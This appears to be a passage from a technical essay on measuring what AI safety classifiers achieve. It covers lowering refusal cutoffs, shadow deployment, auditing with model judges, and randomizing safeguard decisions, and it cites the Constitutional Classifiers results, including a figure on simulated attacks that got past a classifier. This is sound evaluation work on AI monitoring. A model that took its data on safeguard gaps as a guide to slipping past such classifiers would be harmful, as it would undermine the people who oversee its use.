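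The larger difficulty is precision. Slopes are harder to estimate than levels, and we multiply any error in the slope by the distance. In the invented log, the slope of the effect has a standard error of about 0.006 per 0.01 of score, three times the slope itself. With the same window of 0.05 on each side, the estimates are:

| Cutoff lowered by | Extra firings | Harms averted if the effect is constant | Harms averted using the slope | Standard error using the slope |
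|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 16 | 15.6 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 80 | 70 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 4,000 | 160 | 120 | 129 |

The estimate is more than twice its standard error at 0.01 but smaller than its standard error at 0.10. With ten times as much data, the standard error for the same 4,000 firings would fall to about 41. That calculation still assumes that the lines remain straight to 0.70, which no amount of data from above the cutoff can confirm.

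### Using a second cutoff

A second cutoff can replace some of this extrapolation with data. Suppose a developer uses a cutoff of 0.80 in its chat app and 0.70 in its coding tool. The log then includes cases where the safeguard fired on requests scoring between 0.70 and 0.80, but only from the coding tool, whose users may differ from the chat app's.

*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) defines a separate effect for each cutoff in this situation. Subtracting the effect at 0.70 for coding users from the effect at 0.80 for chat users doesn't show how the effect changes with the score, because the populations also differ.

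In *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2018) adjust for the difference between populations by measuring the gap between the two groups at a score where both are untreated and assuming that it stays the same at other scores. Their example is a Colombian student loan programme that ranked applicants by exam results, with 1 as the best rank. From 2000 to 2008, students needed a rank of 850 or better. The cutoff later became 571 in some places.

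At rank 650, students under the old rule were eligible for a loan, and 75.6% went on to higher education. Students under the stricter rule were not eligible, and 70.6% enrolled. This 5-point difference understates the effect of the loans. Among ineligible students at rank 850, enrolment was 14.2 points lower under the old rule than under the stricter one, so the two groups differed even without loans. Correcting for this gap gives an effect of about 19 points at rank 650, with an interval from 8 to 34, compared with 13.7 points at rank 850.

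This calculation estimates the effect on people who already receive the treatment. For the coding tool, it would estimate what the safeguard now achieves by firing between 0.70 and 0.80, and so what the developer would lose by raising that cutoff.

Lowering the chat app's cutoff requires the reverse calculation. Suppose the harm rate after a firing at a score of 0.80 is 6% in the chat app and 4% in the coding tool, a gap of 2 points. If the coding tool's rate after a firing at 0.75 is 2.5%, adding the same gap gives a prediction of 4.5% for the chat app. The harm rate without a firing at 0.75 is 7.5% in the chat log, so a firing there would avert 0.03 harms on average.

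Cattaneo and colleagues warn that this direction needs a stronger assumption. The gap between the groups must stay constant after treatment, which amounts to assuming that the treatment works equally well in both. A developer can check whether the two curves are parallel above 0.80, where the safeguard fires in both products. Parallel curves there make the assumption more plausible below 0.80 but don't prove it. If the developer had assigned the two cutoffs at random, it could compare the groups directly.

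### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A developer with only one cutoff can state an assumption and report the range that follows from it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the log where it has evidence and calculate the best and worst cases elsewhere. For a lower cutoff, the only unknown is how often harm would occur after the safeguard fires on requests that now pass.

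The weakest assumption is that this rate lies between 0 and 100%. In the invented log, lowering the cutoff by 0.10 could then avert as many as 300 harms or cause as many as 3,700, so we can't tell whether it would reduce harm or increase it.

Smoothness is more informative. Suppose the harm rate after a firing can't change by more than L for each unit of score. Below the cutoff, it must then satisfy

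μ₁(c) − L(c − s) ≤ μ₁(s) ≤ μ₁(c) + L(c − s)

If L is 0.5 percentage points per 0.01, the rate at 0.79 is between 5.5% and 6.5%, and the rate at 0.70 is between 1% and 11%.

Monotonicity means the curve never changes direction. If requests with lower scores are less dangerous, the harm rate after a firing should not rise as the score falls, so it can't exceed 6% anywhere below 0.80. This assumption seems reasonable for misuse if the classifier ranks requests well. It is harder to defend for abandoned tasks, because ordinary users might be more or less likely to give up after a refusal.

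These are the resulting ranges for harms averted, before allowing for sampling error:

| Cutoff lowered by | Smoothness only | Smoothness and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 0.05 | 30 to 80 | 55 to 80 |
| 0.10 | −40 to 160 | 60 to 160 |

The ranges widen with the square of the distance the cutoff moves. Moving it ten times as far adds ten times as many firings, and the average uncertainty about each one is also ten times as large. If we assume only smoothness, the range is 2 harms wide for a move of 0.01 and 200 wide for a move of 0.10.

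*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses such bounds to choose the policy with the best worst case, keeping the existing rule wherever a change might make things worse. In the invented log, each firing at the cutoff averts at least 0.04 harms, and this minimum falls by 0.01 for every 0.01 we lower the cutoff. If firings had no downside, the safe choice under smoothness alone would be to lower the cutoff to 0.76, which averts at least 32 harms. With λ = 0.02, the safe cutoff is 0.78. If we also assume monotonicity, these two cutoffs become 0.72 and 0.76.

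The safe policy can fall well short of the best one. In one of Ben-Michael and colleagues' examples, the existing rule is to treat people with scores of 10 or more, but treatment would help everyone. Their method lowers the cutoff only to 4, which improves the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone.

The researchers also studied a points system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people awaiting trial. The system flags a risk of violent crime when someone's points reach 4. If the researchers gave a low enough weight to the harm of a new violent crime, their method could safely classify some people as lower risk. If they gave it a high weight, the method kept the existing rule. The data were too noisy to justify changing the system's overall recommendations on bail.

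The answer depends on L, which the log can't fully determine. The slope above the cutoff sets a minimum for L. In the invented log, that slope is 0.3 points per 0.01, so an L of 0.2 would contradict the data, but the curve could be steeper below 0.80. Khan and colleagues recommend trying several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it. Doubling L to 1 point per 0.01 raises the safe cutoff under smoothness alone from 0.76 to about 0.77.

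Sampling error can matter more than the choice of L. Khan and colleagues show that the error in their smoothness bounds shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, when the bounds depend on one score, and as n^(−1/10) when they depend on eight features. Ten times as much data would therefore cut the error by about half with one score, but by only about a fifth with eight features. In their tests, a method based on the work of Ben-Michael and colleagues gave ranges about one and a half times as wide, because it also allows for uncertainty in the fitted outcomes.

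That caution can leave little room to lower the cutoff. In the invented log, the interval for the jump runs from −0.077 to −0.003. Under smoothness alone, a developer who wants a guaranteed benefit even if the jump is only −0.003 could lower the cutoff only from 0.80 to about 0.797, adding roughly 120 firings.

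## Measuring outcomes the log does not record

So far we have assumed that we know the outcome of every request. In practice, we usually don't know whether a request led to harm, and what information is missing depends on what the safeguard did.

| What happened | What the log holds | What is missing | How to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request passed | The request and the answer | Whether the answer was harmful | Label the stored answer |
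| A safeguard blocked the request | The request | The answer the model would have given | Generate an answer in a test environment |
| A safeguard flagged the request for review | The request and usually the answer | The true label, unless someone reviewed it | Review a random sample |

### Selective labels

The third row is an example of the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds the same problem in medical testing, lending and content moderation.

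Suppose reviewers examine 500 flagged requests and confirm that 400 are harmful. The developer learns that 80% of the reviewed flags were correct, but not how many harmful requests the safeguard missed. Those missed requests are the ones a stricter safeguard should catch. If the reviewers picked the most alarming flags, the 80% doesn't apply to the other flags.

Reweighting the reviewed cases may not help. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that the standard corrections for a biased sample often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-makers saw. For instance, if reviewers never open a certain kind of request, there are no reviewed cases of that kind to reweight (a failure of overlap). Reviewers may also know things that the log omits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic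 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) handles that case by reporting a range of possible answers.

Differences between reviewers can provide some evidence. If a developer assigns flags to reviewers at random and one of them investigates twice as many as another, the extra investigations show what the second reviewer is missing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea, but notes that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions.

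Developers have a simpler remedy, which is to label a random sample of answers, even months later, whatever the safeguard did at the time. They can do this if they have kept the text and their privacy rules permit it. Courts lack this remedy because detention prevents the outcome from occurring. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes a similar distinction between outcomes that depend on the decision, such as a new arrest, and labels that annotators assign, which don't.

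### Harm in the same turn and later effects

The requests that a stricter safeguard would newly block pass today, so the log already contains the answers users would lose. That part of the effect is much easier to measure than the rest.

Let H be 1 if the user receives a harmful answer in that turn and 0 otherwise. Let L be the number of harmful answers the same user obtains later, from this model or elsewhere. The effect of a firing on one request is

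(H(1) − H(0)) + (L(1) − L(0))

Blocking the answer makes H(1) zero, so the first bracket equals −H(0). We can find H(0) by reading the answer the user received. This part needs neither overlap nor the assumption of no unobserved confounding, because we aren't using one group of requests to stand in for another. It also works for a fixed cutoff, where the odds multiplier fails.

The second bracket is harder to estimate because L(1) depends on whether users retry, give up or look for help elsewhere after a refusal. The log can show this only for requests like those on which the safeguard has fired. Harms to legitimate users, such as abandoned tasks, are hard to estimate for the same reason.

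The candidate safeguard considered earlier would fire on 980 ordinary requests unlike any that triggered a logged firing. If experts read the 980 answers and find three harmful ones, the developer knows that the candidate would have withheld those three, but still can't tell how many of the users would have given up on their tasks.

Counting only the first bracket can greatly overstate the benefit. In the invented log with a cutoff of 0.80, lowering it to 0.70 would block 4,000 requests that now lead to 300 harms. If each of those harms began with a harmful answer, an audit would find all 300. But the slope-based estimate was only 120 harms averted, because most of the harm persisted even when the safeguard fired. Counting only the first bracket can also understate the benefit if a block discourages later attempts, as deleting comments did on Facebook.

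Harm may not be zero even when the safeguard fires. A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it may stop it too late. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this happened in about 1.2% of 10,000 simulated attacks on a system built at Anthropic. If the safeguard reroutes the request to a weaker model instead of blocking it, that model's answer may also be harmful, so the developer has to generate and label it.

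### Shadow deployment

A developer can find the requests that a stricter safeguard would newly block by running it in shadow deployment, while the old safeguard still determines which requests are blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system is designed to catch requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

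Only escalated exchanges reach the final cutoff. If Anthropic lowered that cutoff and left the probe unchanged, every new refusal would come from the roughly 5.45% of traffic that the system escalated and then passed. An audit of the lower cutoff could therefore ignore the other 94.5%.

Some shadow firings could never happen in practice. If the shadow classifier flags three messages in a row, a live one would have blocked the first, and the user might never have sent the other two. Counting only the first flag in each conversation avoids most of this problem. The shadow classifier also cannot examine a complete answer when the old safeguard has already blocked the request.

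Sharma and colleagues had tested an earlier system, which targeted chemical weapons, on a smaller sample of 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users of Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the two results and reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Both tests used general traffic, which may include harmful requests, so neither figure is strictly a false-positive rate. The 2025 test sampled conversations, but the 2026 rate is a share of queries. If each conversation had eight queries, flagged independently, a rate of 0.05% per query would mean about 0.4% per conversation, close to the older figure. Cunningham and colleagues also list a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the previous generation, which has different models and cutoffs. The drop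 from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

### What 5,000 conversations can detect

A rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate across 5,000 conversations is a net 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the first system, describes the rise as not statistically significant, but the classifier may still have added refusals.

Whether a rise of 0.38 points is significant depends on how we compare the two systems. If we treat the refusal rates with and without the classifier as coming from two separate samples, the rise is not significant once the model's own refusal rate is above about 0.8%. At a rate of 1%, the rise would have to be at least about 0.64 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

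If both systems handled the same conversations, a paired comparison would be more sensitive. It uses only the conversations in which one system refused and the other didn't. A net increase of 19 refusals would be significant unless the systems differed on more than about 94 conversations. A classifier added to fixed answers can only turn answers into refusals, so the systems would differ on only 19 conversations, and the increase would be clearly significant.

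Much lower rates are out of reach for a sample of this size, even if we know exactly which refusals the classifier caused:

| True rate of added refusals | Expected number in 5,000 | 95% range | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 19 | 11 to 28 | Almost 0 |
| 0.073% | 3.7 | 0 to 8 | 3% |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | 0 to 6 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 61% |

A sample of 5,000 requests is too small to distinguish a flag rate of 0.05% from one of 0.073%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 180,000 requests for each classifier. Shadow deployment on a busy product can provide that many, because the classifier records its own decisions and nobody has to label the requests. The developer does need labels to find out how many of the flagged requests are harmful.

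### Auditing a rare band

Harmful answers may be rare even among the requests that a stricter safeguard would newly block, especially if the developer wants a wide safety margin. Most of the answers labeled in a random sample would then be harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles a similar problem. The company samples posts every day to estimate what share of views go to rule-breaking content.

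Pinterest is more likely to sample a post if it has many views or a high risk score. For a safeguard, each request counts once, so the probability can depend on the score alone:

sampling probability ∝ s^γ + ε

Here s is the score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small positive number that gives every request some chance of selection. Each sampled request then counts as 1 divided by its sampling probability, which removes the bias towards high scores. Less accurate scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times.

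An audit would go as follows:

1. Use shadow deployment to list the requests that the candidate would block and the old safeguard passes.
2. Draw a sample that favours high scores, and store each request's sampling probability.
3. Have a language model label the sampled answers as harmful or harmless.
4. Have experts label some of the same answers without seeing the model's verdict.
5. Weight each request by the inverse of its sampling probability and correct for the model's errors.

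Suppose a candidate would newly block 100,000 requests a month, and the answers to 900 of them are harmful, a number the developer doesn't know. To keep the arithmetic simple, the developer uses two sampling probabilities instead of a smooth formula. The labelling model labels as harmful 80% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Higher scores | Lower scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
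| Requests | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful answers | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Sampling probability | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
| Weight | 5 | 20 | |
| Requests sampled | 2,000 | 4,500 | 6,500 |
| Harmful answers in the sample | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Labelled harmful by the model | 118 | 106 | 224 |

The weighted total from the model's labels is 118 × 5 + 106 × 20 = 2,710, three times the true total. The model misses some harmful answers, but there are so many harmless ones that its false alarms far outnumber its misses.

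### Correcting the labels

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, is a common correction. Let p be the share labelled harmful, r the share of harmful answers that the model catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly condemns. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, then p = rθ + f(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.0271 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0091, or about 910 harmful answers, close to the true 900. But the developer has to estimate f, and small errors in f change the result a lot. The result would be about 1,540 if the developer estimated f at 1.5%, and about 270 if it estimated 2.5%. Even if the developer estimates f from 1,000 harmless answers, the uncertainty in f alone gives the total a standard error of about 560.

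*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the expert labels between positive and negative cases to make the interval as short as possible. When harm is this rare, nearly all the labels should go to harmless answers, because an error in r hardly affects the result. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as optional. In production, they prefer to leave the estimate uncorrected and monitor the model's error rates, which works better for tracking changes than for measuring a level.

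A better correction for a rare band uses the experts' labels on the audited answers themselves. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give a general formula that allows some answers to be more likely than others to get an expert label. For a total, we can write it as

Σ w × m + Σ (w / e) × (Y − m)

The first sum covers every sampled request, and the second covers only those the experts labelled. Here w is the sampling weight, m is the model's label, Y is the expert's label, and e is the probability that an expert labels a sampled request.

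Suppose the experts check all 224 answers that the model labelled harmful and a random quarter of the other 6,276. They find that 128 of the 224 are harmless, 38 among the higher scores and 90 among the lower. That removes 38 × 5 + 90 × 20 = 1,990 from the total. In the random quarter, they would typically find five missed harmful answers among the higher scores and one among the lower. Because the experts checked only a quarter of these answers, the weights are multiplied by four, to 20 and 80, and the missed answers add 5 × 20 + 1 × 80 = 180. The corrected total is 2,710 − 1,990 + 180 = 900.

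The standard error is about 126, and the 95% interval runs from about 650 to 1,150 harmful answers. This audit uses about 1,800 expert labels, while a simple random sample would need about 5,300 for the same precision. However, the single missed answer with a weight of 80 contributes 40% of the estimated variance. If the experts found no such answer, the interval would be misleadingly narrow, so a developer should report the largest weights and the number of harmful answers found. On these figures, the stricter safeguard would block about 111 requests for every harmful answer it withholds in the same turn.

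### When a model judge can mislead

The quality of a judge, a model that labels answers, depends on what it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures this quality by J = r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows in proportion to 1/J².

In Fiedler's tests, one judge marked two models' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on the other can reverse which model appears better, and Fiedler found a case where this happened with high apparent confidence. A developer comparing its main model's answers with a weaker fallback's should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately for each model.

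A judge that finds almost no harm may be missing it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns in a production system, and concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge reveals little about the true rate. This is a reason for an audit to have experts check some of the answers the judge passed, as in the example. The judge should also differ from the safeguard, because if both come from the same training data, they may miss the same harmful answers.

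Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the judge again whenever the answers change, such as after a model update. Experts label a small sample of the new answers, and the developer tests whether the average difference between their labels and the judge's calibrated scores is zero. If it isn't, the developer must recalibrate the judge or not report a level. Passing the test doesn't guarantee accuracy within every group, because errors on different kinds of answers can cancel out.

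A test of this approach used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and five model set-ups. Ordinary 95% intervals from the judge's raw scores never contained the true average in 50 runs, while intervals that allowed for calibration contained it about 95% of the time. The check also flagged a set-up designed to be unhelpful, whose answers the judge scored too high. However, the "true" labels came from GPT-5, so these results measure how well a cheap judge can match an expensive one, and agreement with human experts could be worse.

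### When the log has no answer to label

Landesberg and Narayan also tested whether logged answers from one model, once reweighted, could replace fresh answers from another. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the reweighted estimates ranked pairs of set-ups correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 94% for calibrated scores on fresh answers.

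An answer is a long sequence of words, and a model rarely writes what a different model would have written. For set-ups that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of the new set-up. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log alone when that share is below 70%. This is a problem for a developer that changes what the model writes, for example by rewording its refusals. It doesn't rule out using the earlier methods to estimate the effect of changing how often a safeguard fires, because whether it fires is a single yes-or-no decision.

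If a retrained classifier would release some requests that a safeguard has already blocked, the developer also needs to generate fresh answers to those requests to find out what the model would have said. A developer that only adds firings can skip this step, because the existing blocks stay in place.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) developed a method at OpenAI for forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. They took real conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and used another model to grade it. A developer could apply this method to blocked requests by running the model without the safeguard in a closed environment.

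Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test environment and the real product. These are hard to avoid when an answer depends on web searches or on files that have since changed. With a fivefold error, an estimate of 900 harmful answers could mean a true number anywhere from 180 to 4,500, so generated answers are a poor substitute for stored ones when those exist.

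The method also stops after one answer, so it can't show how a newly blocked user would react. To measure that, the developer needs cases where the safeguard actually fired on similar requests. If the log has none, the developer may have to trigger the safeguard on a random sample of them.

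## Adding randomness to the safeguard on purpose

A developer who can't answer a question from existing logs can change what future logs contain. If the safeguard makes a small share of its decisions at random and records the probability each time, some requests will have a propensity strictly between 0 and 1, so the weighting estimator and the other methods for overlapping data will work on them. Hidden confounding is also not a concern for those requests, because a random draw is unrelated to the user.

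### How Stripe let through suspected fraud

The best-documented example comes from the payments company Stripe, whose classifier scores card payments for fraud and blocks those that score above a cutoff. In a 2015 conference talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Michael Manapat explained that nobody can dispute a payment that never went through, so Stripe couldn't tell which of its blocks had been mistakes. Blocking payments also left Stripe with fewer examples of fraud for training the next classifier. In a 2018 talk with almost the same title, Manapat described a classifier that looked much worse when retrained a year later with the same method. Manapat attributed most of the decline to the missing data on blocked payments, although fraudsters also adapt.

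Stripe's first solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked, so each released payment represented 20 of them. In Manapat's invented figures, 100,000 of a million payments score above the cutoff of 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 fraudulent payments above the cutoff. Another 10,000 fall below it, so the classifier catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

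Releasing 5% of blocked payments regardless of score wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and releasing it teaches Stripe little. Stripe therefore made the chance of release fall as the score rises. In the talk's examples, the chance is 30% at a score of 55, 20% at 65, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. Each released payment gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of release. Manapat compared this to a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month and wants to spend it where the classifier is least certain.

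For every payment, Stripe logged the score, the chance of release, the decision the classifier alone would have made and the action the system took. The company could then test any number of new cutoffs or classifiers on the same log.

A fraudster may try the same card ten times, and those attempts aren't independent, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking a whole payment session together. Very small release probabilities also made the estimates unstable, because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could shift them sharply when it entered or left Stripe's 90-day monitoring window.

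Stripe has published little about the method since. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another 2018 talk, Leela Senthil Nathan reported that the company had tried two approaches to this kind of evaluation and preferred one, but the published abstract doesn't identify them. Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, reports that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. It doesn't mention random releases, but to calculate the 0.1%, Stripe must have some way of estimating what would have happened to the payments it blocked.

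### Who pays for the evidence

Manapat also used the log to evaluate a stricter cutoff of 40 without blocking any more payments. This was possible because Stripe already knew which payments scoring between 40 and 50 were fraudulent. But the calculation leaves out how people react to a block, such as a fraudster who tries another card or a customer who shops elsewhere. For an AI safeguard, those reactions are the main thing missing from the log, and only extra firings below the cutoff can reveal them. Releasing requests above the cutoff shows what a looser safeguard would let through and how many current firings are mistakes.

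Extra firings mostly inconvenience legitimate users, who get a refusal or a weaker answer, but a small number of firings can be very informative. The candidate safeguard discussed earlier would fire on 980 ordinary requests in a million, which could cause anywhere from 0 to 980 abandoned tasks. Firing on a random 100 of these requests would narrow that range to less than 200 tasks wide.

Releases put people at risk who don't use the product and have no say in the experiment. A company can repay a loss from card fraud, which is limited to the value of the payment, but nobody can compensate the victims of a biological weapon. No release probability is low enough for harms of that kind, so a developer who wants to know what the safeguard is blocking should generate the answers in a closed environment instead. Releases are easier to defend for less dangerous requests, especially when weaker models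 without the safeguard would give the same help.

Extra firings can be unacceptable too. A refusal could be dangerous for someone describing an overdose, or for a security team responding to an attack. If a flag can suspend an entire organization, a random flag could stop hundreds of people from working. The developer should exclude such cases before randomizing, and the results then won't apply to those cases.

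For some requests, it is unacceptable either to add firings at random or to withhold them at random. A question about a lethal dose might come from a parent whose child has swallowed something or from a would-be poisoner. An extra firing could delay emergency care, and letting the request through could help with a murder. The developer then has to rely on comparing requests just above and just below the cutoff, or on bounds.

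### Choosing the band and the probabilities

A developer considering a lower cutoff needs to randomise only the requests that score between the new cutoff and the old one. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. Cases above the band always get the treatment, cases below it never do, and chance decides in between. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) studies it for customer rewards and scholarships. Suppose only 15% of people can get a reward. Rewarding the top 10% and a random half of the next 10%, instead of the top 15%, reduces the variance of the estimate of how the effect changes with the score by about 38%, if straight lines describe the outcomes well.

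Randomizing improves precision much more in the invented log with a cutoff of 0.80. That log has 4,000 requests scoring between 0.70 and 0.80, and firing on all of them would avert about 120 harms. Extrapolating from the slopes at the cutoff gave a standard error of 129 for that estimate. Firing on a random half of the requests reduces the standard error to about 30, without assuming that the lines stay straight. Firing on a random tenth, or 400 requests, reduces it to about 45, so most of the improvement comes from the first few hundred firings.

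The probability of firing should never fall as the score rises. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (Li and Owen, 2022) imposes this rule so that a stronger student never has a worse chance of a scholarship than a weaker one. For a safeguard, the rule means that users can't improve their chances of avoiding it by making a request look more dangerous. Li and Owen show that the most precise design under this rule can always use just two probabilities, one below some score and a higher one above it. But unless those probabilities are 0 and 1, the safeguard would sometimes fire on the mildest requests or release the most extreme ones, so a developer should usually accept less precision and keep the randomness within a narrow band of scores. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) extends the approach to decisions based on several variables, which would suit a safeguard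 that combines several scores.

An easy way to follow the rule is to draw the cutoff itself at random. If C is the cutoff drawn for a request, the safeguard fires when the score s is at least C, so

π(s) = P(C ≤ s) = F(s)

where F is the cumulative distribution of C. If C is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80, then within that range

π(s) = (s − 0.70) / 0.10

The propensity rises smoothly from 0 at a score of 0.70, through one half at 0.75, to 1 at 0.80. Since 0.80 is the existing cutoff, the experiment adds firings and releases nothing. (Stripe's second method is equivalent to drawing a random cutoff above the usual one.)

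Near the ends of the range the probabilities approach 0 and 1, which would produce the same enormous weights that troubled Stripe. The developer can prevent this by setting C to exactly 0.70 in a tenth of draws and exactly 0.80 in another tenth. The propensity for scores from 0.70 up to 0.80 is then

π(s) = 0.1 + 0.8 × (s − 0.70) / 0.10

and no weight in the band exceeds 10. The log should store this probability along with the cutoff drawn, because nobody can recover it reliably later.

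### Choosing the unit and fixing the rules

If every request gets its own random draw, a user who is refused can resend the same text and may get through. The developer can avoid this by making one draw per conversation or account and reusing it. One draw per conversation suits a fallback that lasts for the rest of the conversation, while one per account is better for measuring slower effects, such as cancelled subscriptions. If users keep the same cutoff long enough to notice it, the experiment can also reveal how they change their behaviour in response. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) separates these changes from the effect of the treatment itself.

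Randomizing larger units has two drawbacks. The same accounts receive all the extra refusals, and requests from one account resemble each other, so each adds less information. With m requests per account and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many requests. With five requests per account and a correlation of 0.1, it needs 40% more requests.

Before starting, the developer should write down one main measure of harm, one main measure of disruption, and how long to wait before measuring each. Stripe's disputes took so long to arrive that Manapat left out the most recent 60 days of payments. The people or models that label outcomes should do so the same way for both groups and, where possible, without knowing which requests the safeguard fired on.

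The stopping rules should set a level of abandoned tasks or complaints at which the experiment ends early. They should also limit how often anyone tests the results for a benefit, because testing five times during an experiment, each time at the 5% level, gives about a 14% chance of a false positive.

### How much traffic it takes

Let p₀ be the harm rate without a firing and p₁ the rate with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each arm of the experiment needs about

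n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

requests. In the borderline band of the running example, a firing lowers the harm rate from 5% to 1%, so n is about 280. In the elevated band, it lowers the rate from 1% to 0.2%, and n is about 1,460.

To convert these numbers into days, suppose the million requests in the example arrived over ten days. About 280 borderline requests and 1,470 elevated ones then pass the safeguard each day. The table assumes that the experiment fires the safeguard on a random half of them.

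| Band | Harm rate without a firing | Harm rate with a firing | Requests per arm | Days of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 5% | 1% | 280 | 2 |
| Elevated | 1% | 0.2% | 1,460 | 2 |
| Borderline, harm 100 times rarer | 0.05% | 0.01% | 29,400 | 210 |
| Elevated, harm 100 times rarer | 0.01% | 0.002% | 147,000 | 200 |

These figures are minimums. Even in the first two rows, we would expect only about 17 harms across both arms, and a standard correction for small counts raises the requirements to about 330 and 1,700 per arm. The day counts also exclude the time spent waiting for outcomes.

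Few developers should run the experiments in the last two rows. Refusing 147,000 requests, 99.99% of which would have led to no harm, is hard to justify for one estimate. An experiment on a more common outcome would require far fewer refusals.

Firing on a smaller share of requests spares some users, but fewer than the formula implies. If the safeguard fires on 5% of passing borderline requests instead of half, the formula gives only about 61 firings as the number needed. But if firing did nothing, we'd expect only three harms after 61 firings, so even seeing none wouldn't be significant in an exact test. About 150 firings would be enough, roughly half the 280 in the two-day experiment. At 5%, that takes around 11 days, and many developers could wait that long.

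Disruption is much quicker to measure than harm. If a firing raises the share of users who give up from 20% to 40%, about 80 requests per arm are usually enough to detect the increase. So the developer may learn that the stricter safeguard is too disruptive long before learning whether it prevents harm.

### Randomising the same user many times

Researchers who study health apps face a similar problem, because an app may have several opportunities a day to interrupt someone. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposed randomizing each decision separately. Its example is HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity. At five points a day for 42 days, or 210 in all, the app sends a suggestion with probability 0.4. The outcome is the number of steps the person takes in the next hour.

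The app does not randomize when someone is "unavailable", for example because they are driving or have turned suggestions off, so the result describes only the moments when a suggestion would have been appropriate. A safeguard experiment can likewise leave emergencies and requests that the existing safeguard already blocks out of the randomization.

If people are available half the time, 42 participants are enough to detect an average effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, assuming the effect changes smoothly over the study. A trial that used each person once would need about 3,300 participants. The repeated design needs far fewer people but still uses many decisions, since 42 people available for half of 210 decisions provide 4,410. This limits the benefit for a safeguard, because only 0.4% of requests in the running example are borderline, and an account that sent 210 requests would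 usually have one or none. The design is more useful for heavy users whose work keeps them near the cutoff, such as security researchers.

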